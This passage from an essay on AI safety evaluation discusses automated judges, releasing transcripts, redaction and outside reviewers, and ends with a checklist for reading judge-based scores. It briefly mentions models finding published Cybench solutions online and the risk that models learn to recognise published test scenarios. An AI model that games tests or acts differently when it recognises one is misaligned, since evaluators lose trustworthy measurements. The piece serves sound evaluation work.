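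The guidance lists a model grading itself or related models as a common fault, and Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise did this. The summer 2026 study used GPT-5.5 as a judge, which avoided the problem for the Claude models but created it for OpenAI's. When a comparison includes models from every leading developer, any leading model used as a judge is related to some of the models it grades. A second judge from another company would help, provided the evaluator publishes both sets of verdicts.

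### Should evaluators release their transcripts?

The argument for releasing transcripts is that outsiders can't otherwise check the results. In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained in *HELM Safety* that outside safety tests were often opaque. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had published results for five models without naming them, and other researchers could not verify the tests that independent evaluators had run for OpenAI and Anthropic. With the transcripts, outsiders could try another judge or rubric, or find a fault the original team never looked for.

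One drawback of publishing a transcript is that it reveals the test question and often the answer. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they stay out of training data, and models with internet access have already found published solutions to Cybench puzzles. A model could also learn to recognise a published scenario as a test. These problems matter much less for tests the evaluator no longer plans to use.

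Some transcripts are dangerous to publish in full. Bowman and colleagues removed the details from published excerpts in which models explained how to make a biological weapon and illegal drugs. This was sensible, but readers would need those details to judge whether the instructions were usable. For the most dangerous subjects, publication can't replace a review of the full text by someone qualified.

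Transcripts can also contain trade secrets or private information. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Privacy matters most when a developer measures behaviour in real use, because users may have told the model about their health, work or families. Removing names may not make such a conversation anonymous.

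None of this is a good reason to withhold the judge's name or the counts from a human audit. The counts fit in a table of four numbers, which reveals no test items, recipes or customers. Publishing that table for each tested model would let readers estimate how far off the score might be, even if every transcript stayed private.

Developers have begun to rely on outside readers to review transcripts. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Such a team could read all the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others, then publish how many verdicts it overturned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. The public also has to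 trust the evaluator unless it can read the transcripts itself. The best arrangement is probably to publish transcripts from retired tests, with the dangerous details removed, and to use outside readers for the rest.

### What to look for beside a score

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking two questions of any result: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Canada's innovation department, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, tells evaluators to report potential sources of error as well as their methods and test setup. For a score from an automated judge, a reader should look for:

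- **The judge and its input.** Which model or program gave the verdicts, and did it see the whole transcript, including tool outputs, or only the final answer?
- **The rubric.** What counts as harmful, cheating or a pass, and does that match the claim?
- **Errors in both directions.** How many harmless runs did the judge flag, and how many harmful ones did it miss?
- **Errors for each model.** Did people check the judge on transcripts from every model in the comparison?
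- **Human reading.** How many transcripts did people read, how did they choose them, and did they include runs that the judge had not flagged?
- **Excluded and disputed runs.** What happened to unreadable verdicts, refusals, broken tasks and cheating?
- **The interval.** Does it include uncertainty about the judge, or only sampling noise?
- **Outside access.** Can anyone who doesn't work for the developer or evaluator read the transcripts?
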